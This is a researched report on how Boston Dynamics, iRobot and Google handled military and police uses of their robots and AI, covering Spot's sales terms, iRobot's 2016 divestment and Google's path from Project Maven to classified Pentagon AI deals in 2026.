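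These penalties help only if Boston Dynamics learns of a breach. Smithsonian Magazine reported that the company has admitted it can't vet buyers perfectly, and The Robot Report's *Spot commercial availability a milestone for quadrupeds* predicted in 2020 that the terms would be "very hard to enforce". A second-hand buyer who never agreed to the terms would still have no license for the software. A government could negotiate an exception, since the two sides can amend the contract in writing.

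Disabling a robot may also take longer than the contract suggests. In February 2021, Perry told Digital Trends that the company could not reach into a Spot and "flip a switch" (*They strapped a paintball gun onto a Spot robot*). It could revoke the license tied to the robot's serial number, which would cut the robot off from the server that supplies its updates. Perry said the robot would then no longer be active. An army that kept its robots offline might be able to go on using them for some time.

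### The paintball gun

Perry was responding to a project by MSCHF, a Brooklyn art collective that had bought a Spot and mounted a paintball gun on its back. MSCHF planned an event for February 24, 2021, in which strangers on the internet would take turns driving the robot around a gallery and firing the gun. Its members argued that Boston Dynamics' popular videos of dancing robots were making people comfortable with a machine that came out of military research.

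When MSCHF first approached Boston Dynamics about a project with Spot, Perry suggested having the robot paint pictures with its arm. MSCHF later came back with the paintball plan, and Perry said the company did not want customers putting guns on the robot. According to MSCHF, Boston Dynamics offered it two more Spots for free if it removed the gun. The company then condemned any portrayal of its technology that "promotes violence, harm, or intimidation", as The Conversation's *Is Spot a good dog?* reported. MSCHF held the event anyway, and it ended with the robot malfunctioning.

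Perry nevertheless told Digital Trends that it was "unclear" whether the project broke the terms of sale. This is odd, because he had refused to sell to the haunted house over its plan to scare people. MSCHF was shooting at artworks, not people, so the answer may have depended on whether a paintball gun counts as a weapon. Boston Dynamics knew who the customer was, and MSCHF was advertising its plans, but the company still didn't prevent the event. It would have less chance of stopping a customer who kept its plans quiet.

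### French soldiers

In April 2021, photographs appeared of Spot with soldiers at Saint-Cyr, France's leading military academy. Over two days, students had practiced seizing a crossroads, defending a position by day and night, and fighting in a town. They ran each exercise once with robots and once without, and Spot apparently scouted ahead. One student reported "dying" in the urban exercise without robots but surviving when a robot went in first. However, the robots slowed the soldiers down, and someone had to carry Spot out of one exercise after its battery ran out.

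Nobody appears to have mounted a gun on Spot, but the French were also testing a tracked robot with an automatic cannon, the OPTIO-X20. If Spot finds an enemy position that soldiers or another robot then fire on, Spot has arguably helped to enable a weapon. The Verge's reporter thought the distinction between scouting and harming seemed weak when the scouting led to a fight.

Boston Dynamics learned about the exercise from the press. It knew the French military had some of its robots, which had come through Shark Robotics, a European distributor. Freethink's *Robot dog helps military students "survive" combat training* reported that Shark had sold a Spot to the school, while Engadget's *Boston Dynamics' Spot robot tested in combat training with the French army* described the robots as on loan from Shark and the French arms maker Nexter. In either case, the soldiers got the robot through a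 distributor, which made it harder for Boston Dynamics to check how they used it.

Perry called it "perfectly valid" for armies to use robots to take people out of harm's way. But he said the company was "still evaluating" whether to ban unarmed military uses and wanted to know whether robots deployed near the front were helping to harm people. Boston Dynamics has since accepted unarmed military work in general. In October 2022 it pointed reporters to a blog post that supported police, fire and military uses of this kind, according to Gizmodo's *Boston Dynamics Promises Not to Make a Robocop*. The Dutch Ministry of Defense later became a customer. The company's published terms and principles still don't say whether Spot may scout for an attack.

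### Police departments

Police use is much more common. By November 2025, more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the United States and Canada had Spots, according to company figures in *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing* (Kelly, 2025). About 2,000 of the robots were in use worldwide, mostly by industrial customers. The Massachusetts State Police, which had borrowed one for three months in 2019, now owned two, which had cost about $250,000 each with accessories.

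The New York Police Department gave up its Spot robot in April 2021, as Morris (2021) reported in *Bad dog! NYPD kennels its robotic K9 after backlash*. New Yorkers had seen videos of the robot entering a public housing project, and critics objected to the surveillance and the expense. The department ended its $94,000 contract early. Nobody had accused it of arming the robot, so the terms of sale had nothing to do with the decision. The department later restarted the program and bought two Spots.

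A 2024 police operation in Hyannis, Massachusetts, came closer to breaking the terms. A man had taken his mother hostage at knifepoint and fired at officers. Police sent in Spot to corner him, then used tear gas. "The suspect was stunned", said John Ragosa, the trooper who operated the robot. Using a robot to corner a man could well count as intimidation, which the contract forbids in the same sentence as weapons. Yet the state police still had both robots a year later, and Ragosa hoped to get a third. Few people would want the company to punish the officers, but the case suggests that it applies the ban on intimidation less strictly to police than it did to the haunted house.

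Civil liberties groups want laws instead of company rules. Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts told WBUR that a terms of service agreement was "just insufficient". Dallas police turned an ordinary robot into a weapon in 2016, when they killed a sniper with a bomb-disposal robot carrying explosives.

### The 2022 open letter

On October 6, 2022, Boston Dynamics and five other robotics organizations published an open letter against arming their robots. The other signatories included Agility Robotics, which makes two-legged warehouse robots; ANYbotics, a Swiss maker of four-legged robots for industrial inspection; and Unitree, a Chinese company that sells cheaper robot dogs. Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian maker of research robots that had promised in 2014 not to build "killer robots", also signed. The sixth signatory was Open Robotics, the software group that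 had supplied the simulator for DARPA's Robotics Challenge. It had spent a year discussing the problem with other companies, according to Scott in *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*.

The full text, which Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022) printed, contains three promises:

- The signatories will not arm their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software behind them, and will not support others who do.
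- They will review what customers plan to do with the robots "when possible".
- They will explore technical features that could reduce the risk of someone adding a weapon.

The promise covers only general-purpose robots, not those built specifically for military use. The signatories wrote that they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that governments use to defend themselves and enforce their laws. They did not promise to refuse military customers, and they set up no body to investigate complaints or expel a member. Boston Dynamics claimed to go further on its own, telling Vice that it would not weaponize "any of our robots, period" (*Robot Dog Maker Boston Dynamics Pledges Not to Let Its Robots Kill*).

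Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, was open about the commercial motive. He worried about individuals putting weapons on commercially available robots, and said the public had to trust the technology before society would broadly accept it. Perry had given the Associated Press a similar reason when Spot went on sale two years earlier. One widely shared video of a homemade armed robot could do real damage to a company hoping to put robots in factories and public places. The decision seems to have been about reputation and strategy, and neither man mentioned pressure from employees.

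The pledge also did not bind Hyundai, so another company in the group could build an armed walking robot without breaking it. Stop Killer Robots' *Robotics industry takes a stand* reported that Hyundai Rotem was developing a "multi-legged walking defense robot" with weapons for counterterrorism missions. Rotem's announcement of that robot also described another of its military robots, which had both legs and wheels, as "based on Spot". The announcement doesn't establish that the Spot-based robot carried a weapon, or that Boston Dynamics had helped with the armed one. Such help would have been hard to reconcile with Boston Dynamics' promise not to support others in arming robots.

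### Unitree and the Chinese army

There was already reason to doubt Unitree's commitment when the letter came out. An exhibitor at a Russian arms fair had recently shown what appeared to be a modified Unitree robot dog carrying a grenade launcher. According to The Independent's *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponise its mechanical humans or dogs*, Unitree seemed to have no safeguards against such uses. Its terms warned only that the warranty would not cover damage from "unauthorised modification". Boston Dynamics explicitly bans buyers from arming Spot, and a buyer who adds a gun loses the warranty and may lose the use of the robot.

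In May 2024, the Chinese army showed a robot dog with a rifle on its back during a joint exercise with Cambodia. Observers linked the army's robot dogs to Unitree, which has said it does not sell to the Chinese military. That could be true even if the robots were Unitree's, because an army can buy a commercial robot from a dealer and another company can add the gun. Whether Unitree broke its promise not to "support others" would then depend on what it knew, which outsiders have little way to find out. The other signatories had no agreed procedure for investigating.

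Unitree's robots are also connected to the American research that built Boston Dynamics. Martina (2026) reported in *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs* that Unitree based its most successful robot dogs on innovations that US military funding had helped to produce. A use restriction in the Spot contract does not affect a competitor that learns from the same research and builds its own machine.

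### Ghost Robotics

Ghost Robotics, a Philadelphia company that makes four-legged robots similar to Spot, lets its customers arm them. Weapons makers have mounted guns on its robots. Jiren Parikh, its chief executive when the letter came out, said that Ghost would not tell government customers how to use their robots. The company instead limited its buyers to the United States and allied governments. In 2021 the US Air Force was testing Ghost's robots as replacements for fixed security cameras. LIG Nex1, a South Korean missile maker, bought 60% of the company in 2024 for about $240 million.

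Each company's policy suits its customers. Ghost relies on military buyers and would risk much of its business if it copied the Spot terms. Boston Dynamics sells mainly to manufacturers and utilities, some of which might not want to buy from a company whose robots carry guns, so the ban has probably lost it little business so far. The ban affects armies less than it affects Boston Dynamics, because an allied government that wants an armed robot dog can buy one from Ghost.

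### Government sales and a new chief executive in 2026

The clearest sign of growing government demand in 2026 was an August notice from the US Department of Homeland Security about a possible purchase of Spots and accessories for $1 million to $2 million. TechSpot's *Boston Dynamics' Spot robot dogs could soon be working with ICE* (2026) linked the notice to Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants. At the price the Massachusetts police paid, that amount would buy four to eight robots. Such a sale would not break the weapons ban, but using Spots in immigration raids would raise the question of intimidation far more often than using them for bomb disposal does. The ethical principles also rule out uses that violate privacy or civil rights laws, and Boston Dynamics would have to decide how closely to check that buyers comply.

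That decision would now fall to Rohit Prasad, a former head of AI at Amazon, who became chief executive on October 7, 2026. Pearl (2026) reports in *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout* that Playter had resigned earlier in the year and that other senior managers had left around the same time. The company is shifting its focus from Spot to Atlas, its humanoid. In May, it told investors that it planned to make 30,000 humanoids by 2028, 25,000 for Hyundai's and Kia's own factories and 5,000 for outside buyers. The Spot terms don't apply to Atlas, so until Boston Dynamics publishes similar terms for it, the public commitment against arming Atlas rests on the ethical principles and the 2022 letter.

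## iRobot sells its military robot division, 2016

iRobot, the American company behind the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, also made the PackBot, a small tracked robot that soldiers used to examine roadside bombs. In April 2016 it sold the division that built the PackBot for at most $45 million. Unlike Google, which was then trying to sell Boston Dynamics, iRobot had built up its military business itself and had relied on it for much of its income.

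### Vacuum cleaners and bomb disposal

Colin Angle, Helen Greiner and Rodney Brooks founded iRobot in 1990, and Angle still ran the company when it sold the division. iRobot's PackBot robot has flippers that help it climb stairs and cross rubble, and its computer has to survive a fall of more than ten feet onto concrete. Troops in Iraq and Afghanistan used it to inspect suspicious objects from a safer distance. In September 2009 the US Army ordered 486 PackBots for $35.3 million, the largest single military order the company had received (iRobot, 2009).

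The Roomba and the PackBot both used a family of control software called AWARE. iRobot's *Form 10-K* (2011), its annual report to US regulators, describes how the company used expertise from government-funded research in its other products and expertise from consumer products in its military ones. Angle later told shareholders that cash from the military division had paid for the patents on which iRobot built its home robot business.

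By the start of 2011 iRobot had sold about 6 million home robots and just over 3,500 military ones. The military robots cost between $20,000 and $195,000 each, so selling a few hundred a year brought in a large part of the company's revenue. The figures below come from iRobot's annual reports, except the division's 2011 figure, which is estimated from the 9% growth the company announced for that year.

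| Year | Total revenue | Military division | Division's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2008 | $307.6 million | $134.0 million | 43.6% |
| 2009 | $298.6 million | $132.8 million | 44.5% |
| 2010 | $401.0 million | $171.6 million | 42.8% |
| 2011 | $465.5 million | about $187 million | about 40% |
| 2013 | $487.4 million | $50.0 million | 10.3% |
| 2014 | $556.8 million | $45.5 million | 8.2% |
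| 2015 | $616.8 million | $55.0 million | 8.9% |

Until 2012 the division was called "government and industrial" and included research contracts that iRobot later counted separately. This change in scope explains only a little of the fall in the division's share of revenue. Adding back all of iRobot's "other" revenue for 2013 would raise the share that year from 10.3% to 12.2%.

### Military orders collapse

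Demand for iRobot's military robots began to fall in 2012, as the wars that had created it wound down and Washington cut defense spending. That February, Angle warned that sales to government agencies might slow. Tobe (2012) reported in *iRobot shares plummet 33%* that the company's shares had dropped by a third and that the head of its military division was about to leave. iRobot's total revenue shrank by 6% that year. In early 2013, Angle told investors that iRobot had "stabilized" its defense business and that home robots would soon provide 90% of its revenue (iRobot, 2013).

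In 2013 iRobot also cut back its government-funded research. It dropped some contracts and wrote off $1.8 million of technology acquired with Nekton, a maker of underwater robots. Research contracts had brought in $40.6 million in 2010. By 2015 they brought in only about $1 million, which iRobot's *Form 10-K* (2016) attributes mainly to a "change in strategy to not pursue funded research". iRobot had therefore given up most of its military research almost three years before it sold the division, but it kept selling finished robots to the Army.

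### The sale to Arlington

Angle said iRobot hired the investment bank Blackstone Advisory Partners in the spring of 2014 to review its options for the division. On February 2, 2016, iRobot signed an agreement to sell the division to Arlington Capital Partners, a private equity firm in Washington, DC. Private equity firms buy companies, usually to resell them at a profit a few years later. Arlington would pay $30 million when the deal closed and up to $15 million more depending on the division's 2016 revenue.

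The price was low. The $30 million was a little over half of the division's 2015 revenue, and the full $45 million was about four-fifths. Two weeks after the agreement, iRobot as a whole had a market value of about $890 million, or 1.4 times its revenue.

Arlington bought the division's assets, including patents and trademarks, so the division's government contracts could be transferred to Arlington only with the government's consent. The sale closed on April 4, and iRobot put the money toward buying back $85 million of its own shares (iRobot, 2016).

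The military robot division was recovering when iRobot sold it in 2016. Its revenue had grown by 21% in 2015, helped by sales of a robot light enough to carry in a backpack. On its earnings call, iRobot said the division had made a profit "for the first time in many years", even after counting its share of the company's overheads. But the division was still small. Revenue from home robots, such as vacuum cleaners, grew by $52.2 million in 2015, nearly as much as the military division's total revenue that year.

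When iRobot announced the deal, Angle said the sale would "maximize shareholder value" by letting the company focus on its "much larger Home segment" (iRobot, 2016). In its annual report, the company gave the same reason and said it wanted to concentrate on software that helps robots understand the homes they work in. In May, iRobot blamed the division's earlier decline on cuts to the US defense budget and told shareholders, "We are no longer in the Defense business".

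### Red Mountain's campaign

An activist shareholder, one that buys a stake in a company to press its managers for changes, had also been urging iRobot to sell. Red Mountain Capital Partners, a Los Angeles investment firm, argued for "selling or shutting down" the defense division in a presentation to iRobot in May 2015. On December 1 it disclosed owning 6.1% of the company. In its published plan, the firm asked iRobot to concentrate on home robots, sell the defense business and close the unit that made videoconferencing robots, as Fortune (2015) reported.

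iRobot agreed to the sale nine weeks later. Demaitre (2016), in *iRobot Divests From Defense Business for $45M*, wrote that the company was selling "after being pressured by activist investors". Angle disputed this. In a letter to shareholders that April, iRobot (2016) said that the sale and the other steps Red Mountain wanted were "all well underway before Red Mountain became a shareholder".

The dates mostly support Angle, although he was defending his board against Red Mountain when he wrote this and had an obvious reason to play down its influence. iRobot began moving away from military research in 2013 and hired its bankers about a year before the May 2015 presentation. It also listed finding possible buyers among its achievements for 2015, which suggests talks had started before Red Mountain announced its stake. Red Mountain probably did not give iRobot the idea of selling, but it may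 have made managers less willing to wait for a better price, especially once the division was profitable again and they could have argued for keeping it.

Red Mountain was dissatisfied with the sale. In March 2016 it nominated two candidates for iRobot's board, its own Willem Mesdag and Lawrence Peiros, and began a proxy contest, in which a shareholder asks the others to vote for its candidates instead of the company's. Red Mountain Capital Partners (2016) told shareholders that this was its first proxy contest in ten years of existence. It cited the sale of the division for "only $30 million", plus the possible later payment, as evidence that the board had failed. Angle pointed out that a year earlier the same firm had been prepared to see the division shut down.

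ISS and Glass Lewis, two firms that advise large investors on how to vote, recommended both of Red Mountain's candidates. Arlington had owned the division for seven weeks when shareholders voted on May 25.

Shareholder pressure can lead a company to divest, as a staff petition can, but for different reasons. Red Mountain complained about costs, returns and how the board spent money, and never objected to the Army as a customer. It also complained that iRobot had sold the military business too cheaply. An investor with these priorities could just as easily push a company into military work if the returns were good.

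### No protest and no restriction

There is no sign that iRobot's employees protested against the military work, or that anyone gave an ethical reason for selling the division. The company's announcements, Red Mountain's letters and the press accounts of the sale discuss budgets, share prices and vacuum cleaners. Some workers may have objected privately.

iRobot's managers also showed no embarrassment about the division. In 2012 the marketing chief for home robots and the acting head of the military unit gave a joint talk on sustaining the American robotics industry, Leyda and Trainer (2012), in *Compelling ROI*. After the sale closed, iRobot called the division "a proud chapter" in its history. The PackBot's main job probably helped, since a robot that keeps soldiers away from bombs is much easier to defend in public than one that carries a gun.

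iRobot announced no restrictions on how the robots could be used, and it did not publicly ask Arlington to keep weapons off them. Angle said iRobot had left the defense business as of 2016, but the company made no promise about its future work.

The iRobot sale is a useful comparison for cases in which employees or the public objected. Like Alphabet with Boston Dynamics, iRobot gave up a robotics unit for business reasons, but without any controversy. A sale alone is therefore poor evidence that a company has moral doubts about military work. The comparison is limited because iRobot's unit sold products that the Army already bought in quantity, while Boston Dynamics had little beyond research machines.

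### Endeavor Robotics and its later owners

Arlington renamed the division Endeavor Robotics, but the Army was still dealing with much the same people and the same robots. The division's managers and staff moved to the new company, which at first stayed in iRobot's home town of Bedford, Massachusetts, according to Robohub's *iRobot sells off defense & security division* (2016). Sean Bielat became chief executive. Arlington Capital Partners (2016) described Endeavor as the largest independent supplier of ground robots to the US Department of Defense.

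In 2017 the Army chose Endeavor to supply a new medium-sized robot for finding and disposing of explosives, under a contract worth about $158 million. That was nearly three times the division's revenue in its last full year at iRobot.

In March 2019 FLIR Systems, which makes thermal cameras and other sensors, bought Endeavor for $382 million in cash (I-Connect007, *FLIR Systems Completes Acquisition of Endeavor Robotics*, 2019). This was more than eight times the most Arlington could have paid iRobot three years earlier, although Arlington may have put more money into the company in between. FLIR had also been buying drone makers. Crowe (2019) explained in *Endeavor acquisition positions FLIR as next-gen defense robot leader* that FLIR wanted to sell complete unmanned systems as well as the cameras and sensors inside them. Endeavor joined FLIR's government and defense business.

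The Army picked the unit again that November, this time to supply a heavier robot, in a deal worth up to $109 million. Teledyne Technologies, which makes scientific instruments and defense electronics, bought all of FLIR in May 2021 for about $8 billion. Robots were a small part of FLIR, so it is hard to tell from that price what the former iRobot division was worth.

The total number of robots delivered grew much more slowly than the company's price. iRobot had shipped about 6,000 military robots by January 2016, and the total had passed 7,000 by March 2019. That is a little over 300 a year, close to the 294 iRobot shipped in 2015 and far below the 871 in 2010. FLIR was probably paying mostly for orders that Endeavor had won but not yet filled.

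Not all of this growth was due to the change of owner. iRobot could have competed for the same Army contracts, and it sold at a bad time, just as the division was becoming profitable again. But it had stopped seeking military research money and was moving its engineers and spending toward home products. Endeavor depended on military and police customers, so it had a strong reason to pursue them. After the sale, iRobot no longer did military work, but the division continued it under owners who wanted to expand it.

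### What became of iRobot

iRobot said consumer robots made up 99% of its revenue in 2016. The company grew for several years and then lost ground to cheaper rivals, many of them Chinese. Amazon agreed to buy it for about $1.7 billion in 2022 but dropped the deal in January 2024, when European regulators were set to oppose it. In December 2025 iRobot filed for bankruptcy, with a plan to hand the company to Picea, the Chinese manufacturer that built its robots and held most of its debt.

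Representatives Ritchie Torres and Zach Nunn asked for a national security review of the takeover. They worried about the data that home robots collect inside American houses and about the transfer of robotics and AI technology with possible dual uses, according to *Reps. Torres and Nunn Call for National Security Review of iRobot Bankruptcy*, from Torres' office.

Before the sale, iRobot had warned investors that its government work might limit who could buy the company, because foreign buyers faced special requirements and might not be allowed to see some of its technical data. Selling the military division removed much of that obstacle and made the remaining vacuum cleaner business easier for a foreign company to buy, even though that business had grown partly out of military funding.

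## Google leaves a Pentagon drone project and returns to military AI, 2018 to 2026

In June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage, after thousands of employees objected. Six days later it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Google dropped that rule in 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini AI models for classified work, despite a protest letter from about 600 employees.

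The military work in this case came from Google Cloud, the division that rents out computing power and software. Google had built the division itself and wanted to expand it, so unlike the robotics cases, this one involves no purchase or sale.

### What Project Maven did

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help its analysts review images from 1,100 drones. The Intercept reported that it wanted to better target air strikes against the Islamic State. Google supplied AI that detected and identified objects in the footage, which would free analysts for other tasks, according to Castelino's *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (2018). The results could help people decide whom to attack, though nothing in these accounts suggests that the software made that decision or fired weapons itself. Castelino thought the work could prepare the way for fully autonomous strikes.

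Google won the Maven contract in September 2017 without announcing it. It worked through ECS Federal, a contractor in Virginia, an arrangement The Intercept described as an attempt to conceal Google's role. Google's executives played the contract down as a $9 million deal, but the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, was trying to break into the government market, which Amazon and Microsoft dominated, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Maven was therefore worth more to Google than the signed contract suggests, although the Pentagon had not committed to spending $250 million a year.

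### The protest of 2018

Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed the contract in March 2018. In April, about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to end the work, arguing that "Google should not be in the business of war". More than 700 academics had signed their own letter by the start of June, and Castelino later put their number above 1,000.

The Intercept counted nearly a dozen resignations and Fortune at least a dozen. Kelleher (2018) wrote in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that "dozens" had left, but the other reports don't support such a high number.

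On June 1, Greene told the cloud division that "there will be no follow-on to Maven". Google completed its existing 18-month contract, which ended in March 2019. It did not promise then to refuse other military AI contracts, and Greene's division was still pursuing a much bigger one.

Employee pressure explains this decision better than it explains any of the robotics sales. The protest came first, the company had expected the business to grow, and none of the reports mentions a commercial reason for giving it up. Greene reminded staff that Maven had always been an 18-month contract, which made the decision sound routine. The fixed end date also made it easier for Google to satisfy the protesters, because it didn't have to break a contract.

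Project Maven continued without Google. Palantir, a data analysis company that does much of its work for the military, took over along with other contractors. These included the AI company Anthropic until recently, according to Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*. Poulson's *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* notes that the targeting side of Maven moved in January 2023 to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite and aerial images for the US government. The erasure of the contract records makes it harder for outsiders to trace who did what after 2018.

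### What the 2018 principles ruled out

Pichai published Google's AI principles on June 7, 2018. They set seven general objectives, such as safety and privacy, and named four areas in which Google would not "design or deploy" AI. One of these areas concerned weapons and another concerned surveillance.

Google's weapons clause excluded weapons and any other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". The surveillance clause excluded technology that gathers or uses information for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". The other two exclusions were AI likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, and AI whose purpose went against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

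Google still allowed much military work. It said it would continue working with armed forces in areas including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and would "actively look for more ways" to help them.

It isn't clear that the principles would have barred Maven. The software's immediate purpose was to sort video, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that "directly" facilitates injury. Kelleher said the vague wording raised doubts about when it would apply, and noted that Google hadn't specified which international norms it meant. But Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, welcomed the pledge.

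A less noticed passage listed factors Google would consider when judging a possible use, including whether the company was providing "general-purpose tools", integrating tools for a customer, or developing something custom-made. Google kept a version of this distinction when it dropped the weapons ban, and the distinction helps explain which military projects the company has accepted since.

### Cloud contracts for the Pentagon and Israel

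Greene also wanted a bigger contract, the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a Pentagon cloud computing deal worth up to $10 billion. Google withdrew from the bidding in October 2018. It said that it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles, and that it lacked the government certifications for parts of the contract. The withdrawal is weak evidence that Google gave up a contract because of its principles, since it might have lost the bid anyway without the certifications.

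In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a contract to supply cloud services to the Israeli government. Transformer values it at $1.2 billion and says it supports Israeli surveillance and military operations in Gaza and the West Bank. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the contract gives Israel's military and leading weapons makers access to advanced AI tools. Google has said the contract is for ordinary government ministries and isn't aimed at weapons or intelligence work.

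Google left Project Maven after employees protested, but when employees demonstrated against Nimbus in 2024, the company fired more than two dozen of them and kept the contract.

The Pentagon canceled JEDI in 2021 and replaced it with the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a $9 billion program that it divided among several suppliers. Google won a share in December 2022. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal* treats that contract as one step in a steady return to military work.

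Google signed both cloud contracts while the 2018 principles were in force. The main purpose of storage and general computing is not to injure people, so a cloud contract with an army did not obviously break the weapons clause. It was much harder for outsiders to check what the army then ran on those computers. Google was able to rebuild its military business under the principles well before it rewrote them.

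### The weapons and surveillance clauses disappear

On February 4, 2025, Google replaced the principles with a shorter set organized around innovation, responsible development and collaboration. The new set dropped the list of applications Google would not pursue. Comparing that list with *Responsible AI*, Google's announcement of the change, shows that parts of it survived in softer form.

| Excluded in 2018 | Position from February 2025 |
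| --- | --- |
| AI likely to cause overall harm, unless benefits substantially outweigh risks | Google still weighs benefits against risks, case by case |
| Weapons and other technologies mainly meant to injure people | No equivalent |
| Surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | No equivalent |
| AI whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights principles | Google says its work will "stay consistent" with those principles |

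Google did not mention in the announcement that it was removing the weapons and surveillance clauses. It said it was updating the principles because AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and because governments and bodies such as the G7 had published frameworks that companies could follow. It also cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". It argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that Demis Hassabis, then head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, had signed the explanation.

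Hassabis defended the change a week later in an Axios interview, *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI*. He said that Google's values were the same but the world had changed. He argued that capable AI models, including Chinese and open-source ones, were now widely available, and that "Western democratic values are under threat". He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, though he added that some countries were building them. Axios wrongly wrote that the deleted section had "prohibited military use".

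The wide availability of AI is a fair argument for selling an army the same model that anyone can download or rent. It does little to justify dropping the weapons clause, which covered technology built mainly to injure people, because the spread of chatbots does not make targeting systems widely available. Hassabis's argument about threats to democracies supports the deletion better, since it is a reason to help build weapons.

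Although the new text doesn't commit Google to making weapons, it removed the sentence that employees could quote against a particular contract. Employees have no comparable rule to cite when Google weighs benefits and risks case by case.

### Gemini at the Pentagon

Google's military AI business grew quickly after the revision. In May 2025 Google Cloud said its systems for isolated networks were authorized for secret military data and that customers could use Gemini at the secret and top secret levels, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*. That July the Pentagon's AI office awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (CDAO, 2025).

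The Intercept later sued for the paperwork and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. According to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), the documents show that the four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", with intended uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". This was a considerable change for Google, which in 2018 had named training and veterans' healthcare as examples of acceptable military work.

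In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a portal that gives its staff access to AI, initially through Gemini. Daily users rose from 80,000 at the launch to 1.5 million by June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). The Pentagon added rival models, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT, only at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). All of this work was unclassified, but the Pentagon also wanted the companies' models on its classified networks, which handle mission planning, intelligence analysis and weapons targeting.

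### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic's terms for national security customers banned using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered the department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts, and on February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept them. The company refused on February 26. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk on March 3, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Anthropic sued, and by May a federal judge had blocked the blacklisting (Urwin, *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*, 2026). But on September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld the Pentagon's decision by two votes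 to one, finding "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling conflicted with a California federal court's decision on a parallel designation and gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On November 20 Morse argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear it.

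### The agreement of April 2026

On April 28, 2026, The Information reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI on classified work for "any lawful government purpose". Anthropic had refused those terms, but OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar ones.

Under the agreement, as quoted in press reports, the AI "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons and their target selection, without "appropriate" human oversight and control. The agreement also gives Google no right to control or veto the government's "operational decision-making", as long as it is lawful. The Information reported that Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request.

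Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, argued that "should not" imposes no enforceable duty, whereas "shall not" would have. Bullock also read the contract as obliging Google to remove any technical safeguard that kept the Pentagon from doing something lawful, which may include some of the uses people fear. Legal experts told Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that US authorities can buy personal data from commercial brokers and analyze it with AI, which in practice can amount to mass surveillance.

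The new wording is also narrower than the clauses Google deleted in 2025. It mentions only domestic surveillance, while the old surveillance clause protected people everywhere. It also covers only autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate" oversight, rather than weapons in general, and the quoted passages don't define "appropriate".

In Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, a Google spokesperson said the company remains committed to a "private and public sector consensus" against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The statement gives Google's view of how AI should be used, but Google does not claim in it any power to prevent other uses. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own safety mechanisms. Bullock thought OpenAI's contract seemed to offer a firmer guarantee on surveillance,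 but cautioned that the company had published only a small part of it.

How much of this is certain depends on who said it.

| Claim | Basis |
| --- | --- |
| Google agreed to supply AI for classified military work | Confirmed by the Pentagon, including by its AI chief, Cameron Stanley |
| Google amended an existing contract and provides API access | Confirmed by a Google spokesperson |
| The parties signed at 4 p.m. on April 27 | One unnamed person, to Bloomberg |
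| The Pentagon may use the AI for any lawful purpose | Unnamed sources, to The Information and Axios |
| Google has no veto, and the limits say "should not" | Contract language quoted in the press |
| Google must adjust safety settings on request | The Information's reporting |

The confirmations come from Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) and, for Stanley, from CDO Magazine's *Google Signs Classified AI Deal with Pentagon* (2026). API access lets the Pentagon's own software send requests directly to Google's models. On May 1 the department named Google among eight companies with agreements for classified networks and said the work would support lawful operations. The announcement is consistent with the leaked terms but doesn't prove them.

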